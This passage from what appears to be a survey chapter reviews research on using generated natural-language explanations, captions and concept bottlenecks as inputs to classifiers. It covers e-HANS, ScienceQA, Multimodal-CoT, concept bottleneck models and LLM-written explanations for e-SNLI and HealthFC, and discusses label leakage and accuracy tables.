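One e-HANS example shows how an explanation can help the classifier even when it fails to support its assigned label. The premise is "if the essayist smiled, the photojournalist avoided the programmer", the hypothesis is that the essayist smiled, and the correct label is neutral. GPT-3 was asked to argue for entailment but wrote that "we do not know whether the essayist smiled", and FLamE used this explanation to choose neutral. GPT-3 had in effect predicted the label, and its explanation passed that prediction to the classifier.

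### Sentence pairs unlike the training data

e-HANS comes from Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They started from HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. HANS generates its pairs from 118 templates, and Zhou and Tan wrote a matching explanation template for each. For example, "the psychologist by the programmers saw the essayist" entails "the psychologist saw the essayist" because "the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist".

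They hoped that explanations would teach a model the reasoning behind a label and so help it with unfamiliar examples. They trained a BERT explainer and a BERT classifier on 1 to 16 examples per template, then tested them on pairs with familiar or new words and familiar or new templates. The classifier read each pair with one generated explanation, and it did worse than a classifier without explanations in all four kinds of test, even with familiar words and templates. Using gold explanations instead of generated ones raised accuracy sharply.

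The explainer failed to generalize. When the words were new, 99% of its explanations mentioned people or places that were not in the input. Training it first on e-SNLI reduced this to about 60%, but the explanations still did not help. For a premise about chaplains near a singer, the explainer wrote about psychologists, a musician and strategists, and added that "we do not know whether the illustrators helped the writer". The phrase "we do not know whether" signals non-entailment, but the correct label was entailment. Zhou and Tan report that the phrase never appeared where the gold explanation lacked it, but this example contradicts that.

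The 100% oracle result on e-HANS is also less impressive because gold explanations for neutral pairs always contain "not know", so the classifier only has to detect those words.

NILE's results on MNLI support the same conclusion. The gap between the baseline and the version trained to reject mismatched explanations was 0.8 points on SNLI and 6.4 on MNLI. For the best version that reads only explanations, the gap was 3.4 points on SNLI and 18.0 on MNLI. The explainer, like the classifier, can fail on a kind of text it wasn't trained on.

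### Training the explainer through the classifier

These explainers all learn by imitating people, but the classifier can also be used to improve the explainer during training. Liu, Yin and Wang (2018), in *Towards Explainable NLP*, tried a partial version of this on product reviews, using the reviewers' short comments on good and bad points as explanations. They first trained a classifier to predict ratings from these genuine comments. They then trained a second system to predict the rating and write comments, with a larger penalty when the classifier's predictions from the generated comments differed from its predictions from the genuine ones. Accuracy rose from 42.58% to 43.67%, or about 15 more correct predictions on the 1,356 test reviews. Because the second system predicted the rating from the review itself, the comments could help only during training.

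*Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation* (Latcinnik and Berant, 2020) uses no human explanations. Its explainer reads a CommonsenseQA question without the answer choices and writes a few words, which a classifier uses to choose among the five answers. The explainer learns only from whether those words lead to the right answer.

The difficulty is that training normally follows gradients, which show how a small change in a model's weights would change its error. A small change to the explainer usually leaves its chosen word the same, so the gradient gives no direction. One solution is to sample texts and make the successful ones more likely. Latcinnik and Berant instead used the straight-through Gumbel-softmax method. For each word position, it calculates

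w = softmax((log p + g) / τ),

where p holds the explainer's probabilities for all words in the vocabulary, g is random noise, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the top word dominates. The result w is a weighted mixture of all the words. The classifier receives only the word with the largest weight, but the method computes the gradient as if it had received the whole mixture. The classifier therefore reads real words, while the explainer gets an approximate signal for improvement.

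This does not ensure that the words mean anything. A strong classifier can answer the question from its own knowledge and ignore them, or the two models can settle on a private code in which words lose their usual meanings. Latcinnik and Berant therefore added a deliberately weak classifier that never sees the question. It scores an answer only by how similar its words are to the explainer's words:

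score = average of (e_c · e_a) over all pairs of words,

where e_c and e_a are the number vectors that represent a word of the explanation and a word of the answer. To help this classifier, the explainer has to write words related to the right answer. The best system trained the weak and strong classifiers together and passed on the explainer's five most likely words.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Words removed at test time (%) |
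|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier, no explainer | 71.0 | |
| Explainer and strong classifier | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Explainer and weak classifier | 58.0 | |
| Explainer and both classifiers | 70.9 | 60.7 |

With only the strong classifier, the explainer's words were meaningless, and removing them made no difference. Adding the weak classifier made the strong one use the words, but accuracy only matched that of the system without an explainer. Removing the words then lowered accuracy by 10 points, but this doesn't show that they helped, because the strong classifier had always had them in training and had come to depend on them.

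The explainer generated "cupboard drawer cabinet closet basement" for a question about where an unused chess set might be stored. The correct answer was "cupboard". Students rated 50 such outputs at an average of 0.74 on a scale from 0 (not reasonable) to 1 (reasonable). The list shows what the model associates with the question, which can help diagnose errors, but it only lists possible answers and gives no reason to prefer one.

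In a version with three-word outputs and only the weak classifier, penalties for repetition and unnatural language cut the share of repeated words from 63% to 19% but also lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 49.0%.

Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024), in *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, found the same problem with photographs. Their classifier takes both the photograph and a generated caption as input, and training on the labels alone ruined the captions. The caption for a photograph of a lynx was the word "when" repeated. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, was still 66.6%, slightly higher than the 65.2% of an image model without captions. On bird species, the broken captions hurt accuracy, which was 61.9% compared with 83.5% for the image model.

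A penalty for differing from the original captioning model's output kept the captions readable and raised accuracy to 67.8% on ImageNet and 81.0% on birds, so readability and accuracy do not always conflict. On birds, even human descriptions gave 82.2%, below the image model's accuracy.

### Rewarding text that helps a separate reader

Recent systems have returned to sampling. The explainer writes several texts for the same input, a second model uses each text to answer questions, and training makes the explainer more likely to produce the texts that score above average.

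Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, used this method to summarize what students know. Gemma 3 12B reads a simulated student's answers to 50 arithmetic questions and writes a summary. The larger Gemma 3 27B then predicts from the summary alone whether the student will answer 20 other questions correctly, and its accuracy is the smaller model's reward. The larger model's weights stay fixed, so the two models cannot develop a private code together, although the smaller one can still adapt its summaries to the larger one's quirks.

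Training raised accuracy and soon made the summaries more useful than GPT-4o's. GPT-5, used as a judge, also rated them as closer to the simulated students' true knowledge. The researchers most wanted the summaries to identify misconceptions, such as always failing when a problem contains a 6, but training did not improve this.

Even without this training, a summary helped weaker models. Gemma 3 27B predicted 62% of answers correctly from the student's record and 78% from its own summary. GPT-4o fell from 85% with the record to 80% with its own summary. It reached 98% when given a true description of the student's knowledge, so the 5-point loss from its own summaries was equal to 38% of the 13-point gain from a true description.

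In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) rewarded an image captioner when a language model that could not see the image correctly answered multiple-choice questions from the caption. They kept only questions that a vision model answered correctly with the image but not without it, so that the language model could not easily score well by guessing. In a test of how much information captions contain, those from the trained 3-billion-parameter captioner did about as well as those from a 72-billion-parameter model.

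In both systems, the writer is not given the questions in advance and must produce one text that serves for several, so it cannot earn the reward by writing down a single answer. But an explainer for a task with fixed labels could write "The label is neutral" and get the full reward whenever that was correct, without explaining anything.

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write out its reasoning and then answer from that text without seeing the question again. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 36.1% to 79.9%. Average accuracy across tasks was within about 3 to 4 points of that of a version that could still see the question. A penalty for departing from the original model's language discouraged private codes. Other models could also use the text, which is good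 evidence against a private code, but they could also use a text that simply stated the answer.

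## Science questions and images: when the explanation misses what the picture shows

An explainer that reads a sentence pair can copy any part of it into its explanation, but an explainer that is given a picture has to put it into words. A classifier that reads only those words cannot recover what they leave out or get wrong. Experiments with illustrated science questions and with photographs show how much this can lower accuracy.

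### What the gold explanation added on ScienceQA

In *Learn to Explain*, Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022) introduced ScienceQA, a dataset of 21,208 multiple-choice questions they collected from school science curricula. Nearly half of the questions have an image. Most also come with a lecture, which gives general background such as the definition of a force, and an explanation of that question's answer. There are only 261 different lectures, so many questions share one.

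The researchers tested GPT-3 with two solved questions in its prompt. This version of GPT-3 could not process images, so it received automatically generated captions instead.

| Text added to the question | What GPT-3 writes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer | 73.97 |
| None | Answer, then lecture and explanation | 75.17 |
| Gold lecture | Answer | 73.59 |
| Gold explanation | Answer | 94.03 |
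| Gold lecture and explanation | Answer | 94.13 |

The gold explanation raises accuracy by 20.1 points over the first row. Lu and colleagues reported a gain of 18.9 points because they compared the gold condition with the second row, where GPT-3 answers before it explains. Its explanation there can't affect the answer, so the second row's 1.2-point gain over the first, if it is more than chance, must come from the explanations in the two solved examples.

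Adding the lecture made almost no difference, with or without the explanation, so GPT-3 either already had the general background or could not use it. It lacked the reasoning specific to the question and often the facts in the picture. For example, one question shows a baby's hand opening a cabinet door and asks about the force. The explanation describes the direction of the force and ends by stating that it is a pull, which is enough to choose the answer without the picture or any reasoning.

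Gold explanations made up for much of what the captions missed, either by describing the picture or by revealing the answer. With these explanations, GPT-3 got 6.0% of all questions wrong. Even if all those errors fell on questions with images, its accuracy on such questions would be about 88%, compared with 67% when it had only the captions.

People who answered the questions without explanations scored 88.4%, so the gold result is again above human performance. Unlike the BERT and T5 classifiers given gold text on CoS-E, GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned on these explanations. It could not have learned the writers' habits from thousands of examples, so the plain meaning of the text was evidently enough.

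GPT-3 was the only model in this experiment, so the oracle result shows how well it uses a good explanation but not whether another model could write one. In the test closest to a pipeline, GPT-3 wrote its own explanation for each of 1,000 questions before answering. It scored 56.0%, compared with 73.6% when it answered before explaining. Lu and colleagues attributed the lower score mainly to outputs that stopped or ran out of space before reaching an answer. If they are right, the 56.0% is a poor measure of the explanations.

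### Explaining a picture without seeing it

In a later experiment, reported in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned FLAN-Alpaca, a version of T5 with about 200 million parameters, on the text of the ScienceQA questions. It scored 81.63% when it only answered, 69.32% when it wrote a rationale first and 69.68% when it wrote the rationale afterwards. No output came close to the length limit, so running out of space did not cause the lower scores.

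Bad reasoning cannot explain the last result, because the model wrote its answer before the explanation. Learning to write long texts may have made this small model worse at choosing answers. But in experiments by Lu and colleagues, UnifiedQA, another T5 model of similar size, had gained 4 points from learning to write the lecture and explanation after the answer.

Zhang and colleagues then used one model, the explainer, to write a rationale from the question, and a second, the classifier, to answer from the question and the rationale. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the pipeline's 78.57% was still 3 points below the model that answered without writing a rationale. The classifier had seen gold rationales but no generated ones in training, so it may also have relied too heavily on the generated ones, as the T5 classifiers did on CoS-E.

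The generated rationales scored 90.73 out of 100 against the gold rationales on ROUGE-L, the usual automatic measure, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Such a high score can mislead, as it does for a question about whether two magnets in a picture will attract or repel each other. According to the gold rationale, the two poles nearest each other are a north and a south, and different poles attract. The explainer, which had no access to the picture, wrote that two south poles were closest and that the magnets would repel.

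The gold text has 46 words and the generated one 47. They share 42 in the same order, which gives a ROUGE-L score of

2 × 42 / (46 + 47) ≈ 0.90.

School explanations follow templates, and most of the matching words come from the template. A rationale can therefore score about average even when it gets the crucial fact and the conclusion wrong.

The researchers examined 50 questions that the pipeline got wrong and found invented facts of this kind in 28 of them (56%). They did not examine correct answers, so the sample doesn't show how often the pipeline answered correctly despite an invented fact.

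### Separating the picture from the rationale

Adding a caption to the input of both the explainer and the classifier raised accuracy only from 78.57% to 79.37%. Zhang and colleagues had more success with Multimodal-CoT, which gives both models image features, the numerical output of a vision model for each patch of the picture. A model that answers from the same features without an explanation shows how much of the improvement comes from the picture itself.

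| Model and input | Answer only (%) | Rationale, then answer (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, text only | 81.63 | 78.57 | −3.06 |
| Base, text and image features | 82.62 | 85.31 | +2.69 |
| Large, text only | not reported | 83.97 | |
| Large, text and image features | 84.56 | 90.45 | +5.89 |

Image features raised the base model's accuracy by only 1 point when it answered directly, but by 6.7 points in the two-step pipeline. With them, the generated rationales raised accuracy instead of lowering it. The two-step pipeline answered about 114 more of the 4,241 test questions correctly with the base model and 250 more with the large one, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

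The comparison still favours the pipeline in two ways. It uses two models instead of one, and its explainer learns from the gold rationales, whereas the direct model learns only from answers. For the magnets, a training rationale shows that the nearest poles matter and which poles they are. The label "attract" gives a model much less information about what to look for in a picture. Some of the 2.7 and 5.9 points may come from this extra training information. A single model trained on both answers and rationales with image features would have been a useful control.

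Both models received the picture, so it is also unclear which of them benefited from it. The rationales improved, with their ROUGE-L score rising to 93.46, and image features corrected 17 of the 28 errors with invented facts. But the classifier could also have used the picture to answer correctly despite a bad rationale.

In another sample of 50 wrong answers, this time from the system with image features, 80% involved failures such as misreading a map or miscounting objects, and 14% involved contradictory reasoning. The rationale was correct or empty in only three cases. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from the explainer, and a classifier that followed its rationales more closely would not have fixed them.

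The gain also appeared on A-OKVQA, another dataset with human rationales, whose questions are about photographs. The base system scored 50.57%, compared with 47.86% for a language-only baseline. That comparison changes both the picture and the rationale, so it cannot separate their effects.

### When the picture makes the explanation redundant

A model that reads both a picture and an explanation may answer from the picture alone. Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa (2025), in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, tested this by replacing the explanation with text about a different picture. Each Gemma 3 model wrote scene graphs, structured lists of the objects in a picture and how they relate, and then answered questions from GQA, a set of questions about photographs.

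| What the model reads besides the question | Gemma 3 4B (%) | Gemma 3 12B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 40.00 | 45.34 |
| Picture and its scene graph | 44.54 | 44.50 |
| Picture and another picture's scene graph | 44.35 | 44.30 |
| Scene graph | 43.35 | 44.23 |
| Another picture's scene graph | 19.05 | 10.25 |

The smaller model gained 4.5 points from its scene graphs, but an irrelevant scene graph gave it almost the same gain (third row), so the content of the text cannot be the cause. Without the picture, both models did depend on the content, and a correct scene graph was nearly as good as the picture or better than it.

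To make the models use the text, Yamaguchi and colleagues had each model predict the answer once from the picture and once from the rationale, then multiplied the two sets of probabilities:

p(answer) ∝ p(answer | picture, question) × p(answer | rationale, question)^λ

The number λ controls how much influence the rationale has, and the researchers chose it using separate data. With scene graphs as rationales, the method beat direct answers on GQA for all four models tested, by 0.7 to 5.9 points. Scene graphs from GPT-4 raised the gains to between 2.2 and 8.9 points, while irrelevant ones made every model do worse than when it answered directly, so the content of the rationale now mattered. Some of the gain may still come from combining two predictions, as it may have in CAGE.

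### Replacing the photograph with a caption

The cleanest way to make a classifier depend on the text is to withhold the picture. Yamaguchi and Nishida's explanation bottleneck models, which caption images, do this only in a variant. In the main version, the classifier receives both the caption and image features, so its 81.0% accuracy on bird species does not show how much information the caption conveys.

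Both versions train the captioner and classifier together. They use the same Gumbel-softmax method as Latcinnik and Berant, and the penalty that keeps the captions readable is the second term of the training loss:

loss = classification loss − λ log p(reference caption | photograph)

Here the reference caption comes from a frozen copy of the original captioner, and p is the probability that the captioner being trained assigns to that caption. A larger λ keeps the captioner closer to its original language. On a dataset of car models, accuracy was 86.6% with λ = 0, 89.5% with λ = 0.1 and 87.6% with λ = 1. Too strong a penalty apparently keeps the captioner from learning the vocabulary of the task. A high starting temperature makes the captioner produce more varied words, and lowering it from there during training added about 2 points to accuracy on cars.

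The table compares versions built on BLIP, a fairly small captioning model, and on LLaVA 1.5, which contains a 7-billion-parameter language model. The image classifier in the first row uses BLIP's vision component.

| What the classifier reads | Aircraft (%) | Birds (%) | Cars (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph (no-explanation baseline) | 77.9 | 83.5 | 90.1 | 65.2 |
| Photograph and BLIP caption | 74.1 | 81.0 | 89.5 | 67.8 |
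| BLIP caption | 24.4 | 19.5 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| LLaVA caption, captioner not trained further | 59.2 | 75.2 | 83.5 | 64.0 |
| LLaVA caption | 64.1 | 80.9 | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| Photograph and LLaVA caption | 78.8 | 83.1 | 92.8 | 73.0 |

With BLIP, hiding the photograph cut accuracy by 50 to 62 points, so the main version's accuracy came mostly from the photograph. On birds, accuracy was 81.0% with captions, while the ordinary image classifier scored 83.5% without them. Yamaguchi and Nishida argued that the captions were essential because replacing them with random words lowered accuracy to 44.4%. That drop shows that the classifier had come to depend on the text, but it hadn't gained accuracy from it, as in Latcinnik and Berant's experiment.

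LLaVA's captions conveyed much more. After training adapted them to the task, a classifier that read only the captions came within 3 points of the image classifier on birds and beat it by 6 on ImageNet. It was still almost 14 points worse on aircraft, where the models to be told apart often look alike. Adding the photograph raised accuracy by nearly 15 points on aircraft but by less than 2 on ImageNet, so the same kind of caption can be nearly sufficient for one task and far from sufficient for another.

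The win on ImageNet does not mean that text is a better basis for classification than an image, because LLaVA is larger than BLIP and has a different vision component, and the experiments do not include an image classifier built on that component. *Reading Is Believing* (2024) also reports that a text-only system outperformed two standard kinds of image classifier, ResNet and Vision Transformer.

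### Removing the name of the answer

This training doesn't stop a captioner from naming the bird or car, in which case the second step only has to copy the name. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this. They told Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, to describe visible features such as colour, shape and texture without naming the category. A program then replaced any remaining class names, and the names of broader groups, with a phrase such as "the object".

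For most datasets, a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL wrote five captions per photograph. RoBERTa scored the classes separately for each caption, and the system averaged the scores. Because the captioner's weights stayed fixed, it could not learn to encode information in the captions that only the classifier could interpret.

| Dataset | Captions only (%) | HybridCBM, which uses image features (%) |
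|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1 | 86.2 |
| Birds | 76.9 | 84.3 |
| Food | 93.7 | 92.6 |
| Flowers | 84.2 | 99.2 |
| ImageNet | 73.9 | 83.7 |

HybridCBM classifies photographs using features, some proposed in advance by a language model and others learned during training. It beat the captions on five of the six datasets, including flowers, where it led by 15 points. The two systems use different vision models, so the gaps don't only reflect what the text leaves out. Still, the captions evidently hold much of the information needed to identify a bird even without its name, since they reached 76.9% accuracy on 200 species, far above chance and not very far below the 80.9% from LLaVA's uncensored captions.

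Cagliyan and colleagues call the design free of leakage by construction, meaning that no image features can bypass the text. The text itself could still leak information about the label. A captioner that recognizes a species may list features it learned in training, including some that the photograph does not show. The description would then convey the captioner's prediction without naming the species. Asking Qwen3-VL to choose the class directly would help test this, but the accuracy comparison does not include those answers.

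### One model, with and without the picture

That comparison is also available for *Relational Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2026), which used the same model to write the explanation and to answer from it, with no further training. The model looks at a picture and writes up to five relations, such as "pancake, is on, plate", and gives each an importance score. It then answers from the question and these relations, without the picture.

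The researchers tested three models on five question-answering benchmarks, comparing answers based on the relations without the picture to direct answers from the picture. Using the relations gave lower accuracy in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Both exceptions were Gemma 3 12B on sets of university-level questions. On those sets, Gemma did slightly better still when it wrote out its reasoning with the picture available, so the benefit came from the reasoning and not from removing the picture.

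On GQA, the study also replaced each model's relations with those of a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, as a stand-in for gold text.

| What the answering step reads besides the question | Qwen3-VL 8B (%) | Gemma 3 12B (%) | InternVL3.5 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 60.7 | 44.2 | 61.4 |
| Its own relations | 55.0 | 17.4 | 48.0 |
| Gemini's relations | 59.3 | 21.3 | 48.8 |
| Randomly chosen relations | 12.4 | 0.6 | 11.8 |

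Gemini's relations recovered most of Qwen's loss but little of the loss for the other two models, so a better explainer is not always enough. Five short relations may be too few for the question, or the answering step may use them badly. Exact matching also marks correct answers wrong when they are worded differently, which could explain some of Gemma's very low scores.

The way the system combines relations is one likely source of loss. It predicts the answer from each relation separately and multiplies the results:

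p(answer) ∝ ∏ₖ p(answer | relation k, question)^(weight k)

Each prediction is based on a single relation. Suppose the question is what is on the plate near the fork. One relation is that a pancake is on a plate, and another is that this plate is near the fork. Answering requires both, and multiplying two uncertain predictions is not the same as reasoning from both facts together. When Qwen read all its relations at once, its accuracy rose from 53% to 59%. The test had only 100 questions, so six more correct answers are weak evidence, but an increase is what one would expect.

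The 2026 study contradicts its 2025 predecessor on whether models ignore explanations when they have the picture. In 2025, replacing Gemma 3 12B's text rationale with an irrelevant one left its accuracy on GQA at about 41.8%. In 2026, such a swap cut the same model's accuracy from 24.6% to 4.5%, and Qwen3-VL 8B's from 52.0% to 26.1%. Yamaguchi and Nishida describe this as low sensitivity, but Qwen's accuracy fell by about half. The results may differ because the 2025 rationales described the picture, whereas the 2026 prompt asked for reasoning towards an answer. Reasoning about another question can contain an answer for the model to copy.

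### Fixed features in place of sentences

All these systems descend from an older design that uses a fixed list of features instead of free text. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) had a network predict named features, or concepts, from an image and then predict the label from the concepts alone. To classify 200 bird species, the network used 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. To grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in knee x-rays, it used 10 clinical signs such as bone spurs.

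The researchers trained the second step in three ways. An "independent" model learns from true concept values, a "sequential" model learns from predicted ones, and a "joint" model trains both steps together. The first two correspond to classifiers trained on gold and generated explanations, respectively.

| Model | Birds, accuracy (%) | Knees, typical error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 82.7 | 0.443 |
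| Independent | 76.0 | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7 | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1 | 0.418 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points on the bird images but did not hurt performance on the knee x-rays, probably because radiologists use those ten signs to assign the grade. With a list that fits the task so well, the sequential model also needed less data, matching an ordinary network after training on about a quarter of the x-rays. Like the projection in Turgeman and Tirer's proof, the bottleneck helps when data are scarce.

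Correcting a model's predicted concepts by hand is like giving it a gold explanation. On the knee task, replacing two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When the researchers replaced all ten, the independent model did best, although it was the least accurate of the three without corrections. A classifier trained on correct intermediate values makes the best use of them, as BERT did with gold explanations on ECQA.

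On birds, corrections also raised accuracy substantially, but they leaked the label, which was the bird's species. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the attributes that most photographs of its species had. If most crows have black wings, correcting a crow's wing colour means looking up its species. They replaced only attributes of visible parts, and described the results as optimistic for this reason among others.

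Cagliyan and colleagues ran a similar test on their captions, but leaked the label more directly. For photographs from the 20 classes that their system misclassified most often, they added the most influential phrase for the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points on three datasets. But choosing the phrase requires knowing the label, and the phrase need not describe the photograph. So although the test shows that a user can steer the classifier by editing the text, a better captioner might not raise accuracy by that much.

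Replacing predicted concept values with true ones can even increase the error. It did so slightly in a joint knee model that Koh and colleagues trained mainly to predict the grade. The model's concepts had drifted from their intended meanings and become something like the private code that can develop between an explainer and a classifier. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes the information that the concepts carry, and its models' accuracy rises steadily as true values replace predicted ones.

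A list of concepts can also limit accuracy by omitting a feature the model needs, since correcting the values of the listed features doesn't supply the missing one. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests concept models on artificial pictures of robots. With one set of concepts, no concept model beat an ordinary network even after its concept values were perfectly corrected. With automatically generated sets, corrections could lower accuracy.

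An explanation that leaves out part of the picture has an advantage when that part is misleading. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against one kind of background, such as a forest path. At test time, they reassigned the backgrounds, so the same species might appear in a coffee shop. The ordinary network's accuracy was 37.3%, and the joint concept model's was 51.8%. Species that share a wing colour appear against many backgrounds, so the background is less useful to a network learning to recognize that colour.

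## Explanations written by large language models for small and large classifiers

Researchers had to train T5 and GPT-2 on human explanations before the models could write their own. Large language models can explain a label when prompted, so researchers can now compare many explainers and classifiers. Dhaini and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral to explain 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and 750 health claims from the HealthFC dataset.

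### Arguments and summaries

HealthFC's claims come from questions that people sent in, such as whether masks reduce coronavirus infections. Medical experts checked the claims mainly against clinical trials and systematic reviews, according to *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024). The experts found 202 claims supported, 125 refuted and 423 without conclusive evidence, so a classifier that always chose the last label would be right 56% of the time. Dhaini and colleagues treated the task as NLI, with five sentences from the evidence article as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

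The human explanations in the two datasets serve different purposes. An e-SNLI explanation is an argument for the label, such as "If the man is reading a paper, he is reading a newspaper." A HealthFC explanation summarizes the whole evidence article, so it can include findings missing from the five sentences, as well as doubts. According to the summary for the mask claim, there are fewer infections when many people wear masks, but nobody can quantify the effect precisely.

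### Gains for fine-tuned classifiers, losses for prompted ones

Four of the classifiers were BERT and the similar models RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT. The researchers fine-tuned them on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, rotating the split until every item had been in the test set. In each condition, the training and test items included the same kind of explanation. The other three classifiers, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, were not trained for the task. Their prompt included the explanation and an instruction to use it.

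The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same classifiers without explanations. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for explainers given no examples and the second for those given four human explanations as examples. The figures for human text were calculated by subtraction from the published differences.

| Source of the explanations | e-SNLI, fine-tuned | e-SNLI, prompted | HealthFC, fine-tuned | HealthFC, prompted |
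|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | +29.0 | +15.5 | +2.7 | −9.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | +19.4 / +17.1 | −7.1 / −7.2 | +4.6 / +3.7 | −7.6 / −6.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +8.7 / +8.3 | −15.5 / −13.7 | +3.9 / +3.7 | −4.3 / −3.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | +11.3 / +14.2 | −10.0 / −11.9 | +6.0 / +7.0 | +5.2 / +1.4 |
| Mixtral | +11.9 / +11.0 | −12.5 / −10.6 | +5.6 / +3.7 | −3.7 / −7.5 |

Generated explanations helped the fine-tuned classifiers on both e-SNLI and HealthFC. They hurt the prompted language models on e-SNLI, whichever model wrote them, and on HealthFC unless Llama wrote them.

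On e-SNLI, human explanations were far better than generated ones for both groups. On HealthFC, all eight sets of generated text helped the fine-tuned classifiers more than the human summaries did, by 0.9 to 4.2 points. That is only 7 to 32 of the 750 claims, and the results varied by several points between classifiers and runs. Still, the human result can't be an upper bound if other text can beat it. For the prompted models, the human summaries were no better than having no explanation.

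### The explainers knew the label

The prompt gave the explainers the correct label and instructions to write one sentence connecting the two texts without stating the label or hinting at it. The generated explanations are therefore closer to machine-written gold rationales than to a pipeline's output, because nobody could produce them for a claim whose label is unknown. The gains of 8 to 19 points on e-SNLI show how useful a model's explanations can be when it is given the label. In *How to Train Your Fact Verifier*, GPT-4o's explanations lost most of their usefulness when it had to predict the label first.

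Some explanations also hinted at the label despite the instruction not to. For the mask claim, which the experts had marked as supported, Llama wrote that the claim "is supported by the evidence", and Mixtral wrote that one of the sentences "supports the claim". Explanations by these two models produced the fine-tuned classifiers' largest gains on HealthFC, and only Llama's raised the prompted models' average. One printed example per explainer doesn't show how often labels leaked, but leaks could account for Llama's lead. Dhaini and colleagues instead suggest that summary-style explanations supply useful background.

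Estimating the gain in a real pipeline would require each explainer to label the items itself and then explain its own labels. The study includes direct labels from only one of the four explainers, GPT-4o mini, and all four had the correct labels when they wrote their explanations.

### Why the prompted models lost accuracy

Surprisingly, explanations from a model that had the correct answer made another model less accurate. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that the prompted models had not learned to use explanations and that the arguments in e-SNLI clashed with the models' own reasoning. But the same models, still not trained to use explanations, gained 15.5 points when the same prompt included e-SNLI's human explanations, which are also arguments. The prompt also asked for the label first, so the models wrote no reasoning of their own before choosing it.

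The ban on hints is a more likely cause. In one e-SNLI pair labelled entailment, a man leans against a pay phone while reading a paper, and the hypothesis is that he is standing and holding a newspaper. Gemma wrote that the paper "could be a newspaper", and Llama that it is "likely a newspaper". Taken literally, both explanations suggest neutral, so a model that has to use either one may well choose that label.

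A fine-tuned classifier can learn from hundreds of examples that this explainer writes hedged explanations even when the label is entailment. That would explain why the same text helped one group and hurt the other. BERT had a similar advantage on CoS-E, where it recovered the answer from human explanations far more often than untrained people did. The evidence for this idea is a handful of printed examples, and breaking down the errors by label would test it.

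On HealthFC, the lack of fine-tuning probably does matter. Every classifier received the same human summaries, with the same caveats, yet the fine-tuned ones did slightly better with them, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen did much worse. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned could easily take a remark about uncertainty as a reason to choose "not enough information".

### How much depends on the small training sets

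The fine-tuned classifiers were trained on only 672 sentence pairs or 600 health claims. Their average accuracy on e-SNLI without explanations can't have been above 71%, because human explanations added 29 points and accuracy can't exceed 100%. With the best generated explanations, their average was therefore at most 90.4%, about what BERT and RoBERTa had reached without explanations when trained on the full dataset.

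Useful text appears to help more when the baseline is weak. With full training data, generated explanations lowered T5's accuracy on e-SNLI, but T5's explainer did not have access to the label, so the two results differ in more than the number of examples. Training the same classifiers on increasingly large samples, with and without the same explanations, would separate the effect of sample size from that of label access.

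Scarce data probably matters on HealthFC too. Generated explanations raised macro F1 by 6.6 to 11.9 points and accuracy by 3.7 to 7.0 points. The larger rise in macro F1 suggests that the classifiers favored the most common label when they had no explanations, and that the explanations helped them recognize the other two labels.

The prompted models started with higher accuracy on e-SNLI, so there were fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that could become wrong. But they still had room to improve, since human-written explanations raised their accuracy.

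### Checking whether the content matters

As a control, Dhaini and colleagues gave the classifiers explanations picked at random from the datasets. These worked less well than the real ones, so the content had some effect. The paper gives no figures for this test and does not report whether random explanations were better than none. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), fine-tuning on random word sequences in place of explanations still improved classification, but those models were trained to generate the text rather than given it as input.

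The researchers also found that explanations closer to the human ones tended to be more useful. Across the eight sets of generated text, word overlap with human explanations (ROUGE-1) correlates with the gain for fine-tuned classifiers at about 0.6 on e-SNLI and 0.7 on HealthFC. Eight sets are too few to rely on, and there are exceptions. For example, adding human examples to GPT-4o mini's prompt raised its overlap score on e-SNLI from 0.333 to 0.366 but cut the gain from 19.4 to 17.1 points.

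As classifiers, both GPT-4o mini and Llama did best with GPT-4o mini's explanations on e-SNLI and with Llama's on HealthFC, so neither model did best with its own explanations on both datasets.

### Do explanations supply missing knowledge?

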